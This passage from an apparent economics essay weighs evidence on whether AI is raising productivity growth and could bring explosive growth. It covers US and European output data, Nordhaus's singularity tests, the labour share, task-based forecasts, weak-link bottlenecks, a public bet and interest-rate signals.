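| Research and development | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
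| Software and artistic originals | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Other capital | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All capital | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Computers and other information equipment contributed less to productivity growth in 2024 than before the pandemic, and a fifth as much as in the 1990s. Software and research contributed more, and some of that is the work of AI companies. Syverson says that AI infrastructure became "unmissable" in investment statistics in 2025, but the Bureau has not yet published this detail for that year. AI hardware may therefore have contributed to productivity growth since 2025, but it cannot explain the strong growth of 2023 and 2024.

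In November 2026, Daly (2026) described "a technology-driven growth boom" in the United States in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum*. She added that AI's effect on productivity did not yet look as large as electrification's. The two remarks are consistent if most of AI's effect so far has come through spending.

### Europe since 2022

European firms could buy the same AI tools at about the same time as American firms, so comparing the two regions is a rough test of whether AI caused the American rise. Output per hour in the euro area fell in 2023 and grew little in 2024, while American productivity grew quickly. Access to AI was therefore not enough to produce fast productivity growth.

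The comparison does not isolate AI's effect, because the two economies differed in other ways. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised energy prices much more in Europe, and many European firms kept their staff when sales weakened, which lowers output per hour. American firms may also have adopted AI faster or used it better. The United States has most of the leading AI companies and far more data-centre construction, so AI's effect on demand should be larger there.

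Productivity growth has since picked up in at least one European country, the Netherlands. Output per hour in the Dutch commercial sector rose 2.5 percent in 2025 as people worked fewer hours, according to ActuMa's *Arbeidsproductiviteit stijgt, maar groei komt met minder gewerkte uren* (2026). Trade and manufacturing contributed most. Trade was also one of the strongest sectors in the United States that year, with rising output and falling hours. One good year in one country could easily be chance, but in both countries the improvement was led by industries that are not among the heaviest users of AI.

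## What the growth record implies for claims about transformative AI

People who say that AI is transforming the economy may mean that it already raises growth measurably, that it will raise growth about as much as electricity or computing did, or that it will bring explosive growth. These claims are largely independent, so someone can believe that AI has done almost nothing for productivity so far and still expect explosive growth within ten years.

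| Claim | Expected in the data now | Expected in about five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI already raises growth measurably | Faster TFP growth, mainly where firms use AI heavily | Nothing definite, since the claim is about the present |
| AI will act like earlier general-purpose technologies | Heavy investment but little change in TFP growth | TFP growth perhaps a percentage point faster, as in the computing boom |
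| AI will bring explosive growth | Much the same as for the previous claim | Growth of 10 percent a year or more, or a steep climb towards it |

Today's data bear mainly on the first claim, and even there AI's effect may be too small to see. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper for the AI company Anthropic, estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14 percent of the work in the economy and that people used it for about a tenth of that. If it raises productivity on those tasks by about 0.35 in logarithms, and labour earns 60 percent of income, the total gain in TFP so far is:

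0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.3 percent

That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year since ChatGPT appeared. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), Jason Furman guesses that AI has added only about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Federal Reserve economists also find a small effect so far in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). AI has therefore probably raised growth, but by too little for national statistics to confirm it.

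The other two claims are even harder to tell apart today. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 range from modest to extreme change, but all start from the same estimates of AI use. They differ only in the gain per task, so they imply a rise in TFP of between 0.25 and 0.38 percent by mid-2026. That difference is too small to detect in any productivity statistic. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

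### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) proposes a way to look for early signs of explosive growth, and defines a singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year. The cost of computing fell by about 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but an economy also needs labour, energy and materials. Whether cheap computing leads to explosive growth depends on how easily it can replace them.

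If the elasticity of substitution between computing and these other inputs is above 1, firms shift so much of their spending to computing as it improves that its share of income rises towards 100 percent. Machines then do nearly all the work, including making more machines, and growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below 1, the other inputs, which improve more slowly, take a growing share of income and hold growth back.

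In Nordhaus's main example, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, but wages still rise extremely fast because total output grows so quickly.

Nordhaus derived five tests from this model and added a sixth for measurement error. The last column of the table compares them with more recent figures.

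| Expected before a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear, about 1 | No clear update |
| Accelerating productivity growth | No: TFP grew 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | No: 1.0 percent a year in 2019–25 |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes, but about a century away | Yes: labour's share is at a record low |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No | No: both have recently grown about 2.7 percent a year |
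| Information capital becoming a larger share of all capital | Yes, but over a century away | Mixed up to 2024: more from software, less from hardware |
| Faster TFP growth outside information technology, if the statistics miss its improvement | No | No: TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025 |

The sixth test works because understating progress in computers makes the industries that buy them look more productive than they are.

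Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards products that were quickly getting cheaper, which would reverse the Baumol effect. Across 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The tests are good evidence that ordinary computing was not leading to a singularity, but weaker evidence about AI, because the elasticity could change. Data from decades when no machine could draft a contract are a poor guide to how easily firms can replace lawyers once machines can. Nordhaus makes a similar point with aircraft. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots.

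### The record-low labour share

The strongest new evidence comes from the labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. In American nonfarm business it was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Nordhaus counts the remaining 47.3 percent, which went to profits, depreciation and other income, as capital's share.

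In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share reaches about 80 percent. Since 2000 the share had been rising by about 0.47 points a year. At that rate, the wait from today's level would be:

(80 − 47.3) ÷ 0.47 = about 70 years

Even with the record low, the projected singularity would come around 2096, close to Nordhaus's original estimate of 2100. However, a straight-line projection would miss a sudden acceleration.

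The labour share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Most of the American decline came before generative AI, and firms gaining market power or moving work to countries with lower wages may have contributed to it. Nordhaus adds that mismeasurement and housing may explain much of the rise in capital's share. Housing matters less for the nonfarm business figure, which leaves out owner-occupied homes.

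Inflation can lower the labour share too, if firms raise prices faster than their labour costs rise. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, labour costs per unit of output rose 1.8 percent in nonfarm business, while profits per unit rose 18.7 percent at nonfinancial corporations. Pay also lagged behind prices in 2021–23. Some of the recent fall in the labour share may therefore reverse if pay catches up.

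If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, we would expect the labour share to fall, TFP growth to rise, and pay in office jobs to weaken relative to pay in manual ones. TFP growth has not clearly risen, so the labour share alone is weak evidence that AI is transforming the economy.

### Forecasts that add up tasks

Economists can also estimate AI's future effect from the work it might do. Two influential forecasts from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, apply Hulten's theorem to tasks instead of industries:

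**TFP gain = exposed tasks' share of GDP × share of them worth automating × cost saving × labour's share**

"Exposed" tasks are those that AI could do or help with. The calculation includes labour's share because AI saves only the labour part of a task's cost. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs as percentages.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
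|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20 | 60 |
| Share of them worth automating | 23 | 50 |
| Cost saving | 27 | 40 |
| Labour's share in exposed tasks | 53.5 | 57 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 | 6.8 |

The two calculations are:

- Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66 percent
- Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8 percent

The second result is ten times the first, though no single input differs by more than a factor of three. Changing only Acemoglu's share of exposed tasks to 60 percent raises the forecast to 2.0 percent. Adding the assumption that half of those tasks are worth automating raises it to 4.3 percent, and adding the larger cost saving raises it to 6.4 percent.

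The disagreement is therefore mostly about facts that surveys and experiments can check. AI can do much more now than in 2024, so the lower estimate of how many tasks are exposed to AI looks less plausible than it did. But AI may be able to do a task and still not do it cheaply in an ordinary company, and the evidence on cost changes more slowly.

The formula covers savings on existing work but leaves out new products, faster research and the extra investment that higher productivity encourages. Hulten's theorem is also exact only for small changes, so the formula is least reliable for the very large gains expected by people who predict explosive growth.

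Korinek and colleagues use similar inputs for their three scenarios but add investment, unemployment and some automation of research. The table gives their results for 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI, percent | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| TFP above its path without AI, percent | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| GDP above its path without AI, percent | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
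| GDP growth over the previous year, percent | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Labour share, percent of income | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Unemployment rate, percent | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

Without AI, the unemployment rate in the model would be 3.8 percent.

Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios and say that none can be ruled out today. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI spreads. They estimate that people did about 1.4 percent of all work with AI in mid-2026. That share would have to grow about threefold by 2030 in the modest scenario and 21-fold in the extreme one. Surveys of AI use could therefore show which scenario is unfolding well before productivity statistics do.

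The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects something close to the modest scenario. In February 2026 it adjusted its forecasts for AI for the first time (CSIS). The adjustment raises annual TFP growth in nonfarm business by 0.1 percentage points over ten years, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). That leaves output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would be without AI. The CBO expects a modest effect because firms typically take years to fit such technologies into their work (CBO report, via Quartz).

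Even with the adjustment, CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects GDP growth of only 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, partly because the labour force will grow slowly. Other economists are somewhat more optimistic. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes a survey with a median forecast of 2.5 percent a year through 2030. Furman expects growth in output per hour to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year. In all these forecasts, AI's effect on growth is roughly similar to that of the computing boom, or smaller.

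### How growth could become explosive

The case for explosive growth starts from the fact that people are hard to multiply. If capital's share is 0.4 and firms double their machines without hiring anyone, output rises by only about a third. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output. Growth would then depend on how quickly the economy could build more machines:

**growth of capital = (share of output invested × output ÷ capital) − depreciation**

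Suppose the economy invests 25 percent of its output, has capital worth 3.5 years of output, and loses 5 percent of that capital to wear each year. Capital then grows 2.1 percent a year, so replacing workers does not by itself make growth explosive. But if better technology doubles the output from each machine, growth rises to 9.3 percent, and a second doubling raises it to 23.6 percent. The growth rate keeps rising as long as technology keeps improving.

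Automated research could supply those improvements. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that growth can in theory become infinite within a finite time if machines do enough of the work of producing goods and ideas. Davidson describes this as a return of the old feedback between population and invention, with AI systems in place of people. More output pays for more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output again.

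Whether the feedback sustains itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has to grow about three times as fast as ideas to keep growth constant. If production still requires people, a 1 percent rise in TFP eventually raises output and the research budget by only about 1.6 percent, so the feedback fades. It can continue only if machines replace workers in production too, or if each discovery makes AI researchers much cheaper. The rapid fall in AI prices makes the second possibility worth taking seriously.

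Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth from AI and found that standard growth models often predict it once AI can replace people on most or all tasks. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *The limits to explosive growth* explains that they and Davidson define explosive growth as world economic growth of at least 30 percent a year. It describes both reports as useful thought experiments with limited methods. A model can show that explosive growth is consistent with economic theory, but how likely that growth is depends on whether the model's assumptions will hold.

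### Weak links

The main objection is that a few tasks machines cannot do could hold back everything else. Charles Jones, who co-wrote both the 2019 paper and the Anthropic scenarios, makes this argument with Christopher Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), where they call such tasks weak links. If AI designs a house in a second but builders still take six months to put it up, the buyer waits about six months.

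Suppose AI makes some tasks completely free and workers move to the rest. The gain in output is:

**output multiple = 1 ÷ (1 − automated share)^(1 ÷ (1 − elasticity))**

The automated share is the share of costs that the automated tasks originally accounted for. The elasticity measures how easily one task can replace another and must be below 1 here. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5.

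| Share of tasks that become free | Output multiple if tasks cannot replace one another | Output multiple with an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.4 | 2 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 4 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 100 |

Even an infinite improvement in half of all tasks would raise output by only a limited amount. This helps explain why overall growth stayed slow while computers improved so quickly. Jones and Tonetti find that the productivity of American capital has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than other productivity. In their account, automation raised growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines.

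But the same table also leaves room for a decade of extraordinary growth, even if weak links rule out endless acceleration. Doubling output in ten years takes average growth of 7.2 percent a year, and quadrupling it takes nearly 15 percent. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, simulated growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent. These results depend heavily on how easily tasks can replace one another, and estimates of that vary widely.

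The speed of automation matters as much as the final share of tasks automated. A doubling of output spread over 40 years adds only about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth. Power stations, factories and data centres take years to build, and economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cited this as a limit on growth even if AI improves rapidly.

### Five assumptions and a bet

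Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are already exploding but think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- AI quickly automates work across the whole economy, not just in software and offices.
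- People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated. If they spend more on human care, land or other things machines cannot supply, those limit growth.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and development, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The first two are versions of the weak-links argument and are the most serious obstacles. The third is less clear. Workers who lose their jobs will buy less, but owners of capital could spend or invest their gains. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about as much as they would without AI, so they could buy about as much. But that model leaves out slumps in demand and cannot show that owners would spend enough.

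Whether all five must hold is also debatable. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent even though automated research adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030. Sustaining double-digit growth for decades may require explosive research, but rapid automation could produce such growth for a few years.

Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about future income levels instead of growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7 percent a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows 16.6 percent a year. At 30 percent a year, an economy would be about 51 times as large after 15 years. The exercise shows how large an economy a forecast of explosive growth implies. A forecast that seems implausible in these terms is not necessarily wrong, because people's sense of what is plausible comes from living in economies that grow slowly.

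Besiroglu replies in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that growth has accelerated greatly before, and that poor countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up. Those countries could copy existing technology, which the United States cannot do. Still, their growth shows that an economy can build factories, retrain workers and find customers at that pace when the technology is available.

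Moll and Andrew Ho have bet $240,000 against explosive growth, and William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have staked $60,000 on the other side. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Ho lose if American real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count, and only humans count toward the population.

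The odds imply a 20 percent chance of such growth. Moll's side gains on average if the true chance is lower, and the other side gains if it is higher. Both Moll and MacAskill could therefore take the bet while thinking explosive growth possible but unlikely. A win for Moll would also be little evidence against a slower transformation, since growth of 10 percent a year, about five times the long-run American average, would still fall short of the threshold.

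### Two tempting inferences

Growth could still accelerate, even though it has not yet. The record since 1980 contains no period in which machines could do most human work, so it cannot show what would happen if they could. Both those who predict a growth explosion and those who doubt it expect slow growth today. In Nordhaus's simulation, decades of fairly ordinary growth come before the explosion, and in Anthropic's scenarios the modest and extreme paths look almost the same in 2026.

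Predictions that explosive growth would be under way by 2026 were wrong. Computing boosted productivity growth for less than ten years, which is a reason to start with a low probability that AI will cause explosive growth. The main reason to expect more from AI is that it might replace people instead of only helping them. The argument that growth is about to take off weakens each year that AI spreads widely without a rise in TFP growth.

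Rapid improvement in AI's abilities does not guarantee faster economic growth. Decades of rapid progress in computing brought only one short productivity boom, and AI's effect likewise depends on how much firms use it and whether other steps in production hold them up. Moll and Imas can therefore expect AI to keep improving dramatically and still forecast growth below 10 percent.

But the history of computing is a less reliable guide if AI can do nearly everything that people do, because the weak links that limited earlier technologies were mostly human tasks. The most useful evidence would show whether AI is removing those weak links, for example whether robots can do physical work cheaply and whether companies can run whole processes without waiting for a person.

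### What interest rates imply

Productivity data describe the past, but long-term interest rates depend partly on what investors expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real rates should be high if investors expect AI to transform the economy soon. People who expect to be much richer save less and borrow more, which pushes rates up. Rates should also be high if investors expect AI to kill everyone soon, since there is little point in saving for a future they will not see. Low real rates would therefore be evidence that investors expect neither outcome soon.

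A standard formula gives a sense of the size:

**real interest rate = impatience + (dislike of uneven consumption × growth of consumption)**

If people discount the future by 1 percent a year and their aversion to uneven consumption is 1, growth of 2 percent implies a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 15 percent implies 16 percent. If investors were sure that growth would be 2 percent for five years and 15 percent for the next five, a ten-year bond would have to yield about 9.5 percent a year above inflation.

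American rates are nowhere near that. In February 2026, CBO gave a two-thirds chance that the ten-year Treasury rate would be between 3.5 and 4.8 percent that year, and expected inflation to settle at 2 percent by 2030. Those figures suggest a long-term real rate of roughly 2 percent. Investors as a group do not seem to think explosive growth is likely within ten years.

Investors could still think the scenario above is possible. If they gave it a 10 percent chance, the ten-year real rate would rise by only about half a percentage point. Government debt or a change in demand for safe bonds could easily hide an effect of that size. CBO attributes higher long-term rates partly to federal debt and partly to faster productivity growth.

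The signal is also weaker if people expect AI's gains to go to a few owners. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI have good reason to save more, which pushes rates down. Faster growth might also attract foreign savings, as Dynan and colleagues note, while a boom in data centres and power stations would push rates up. Investors may also be wrong about AI, since bond prices reflect only what buyers and sellers believe.
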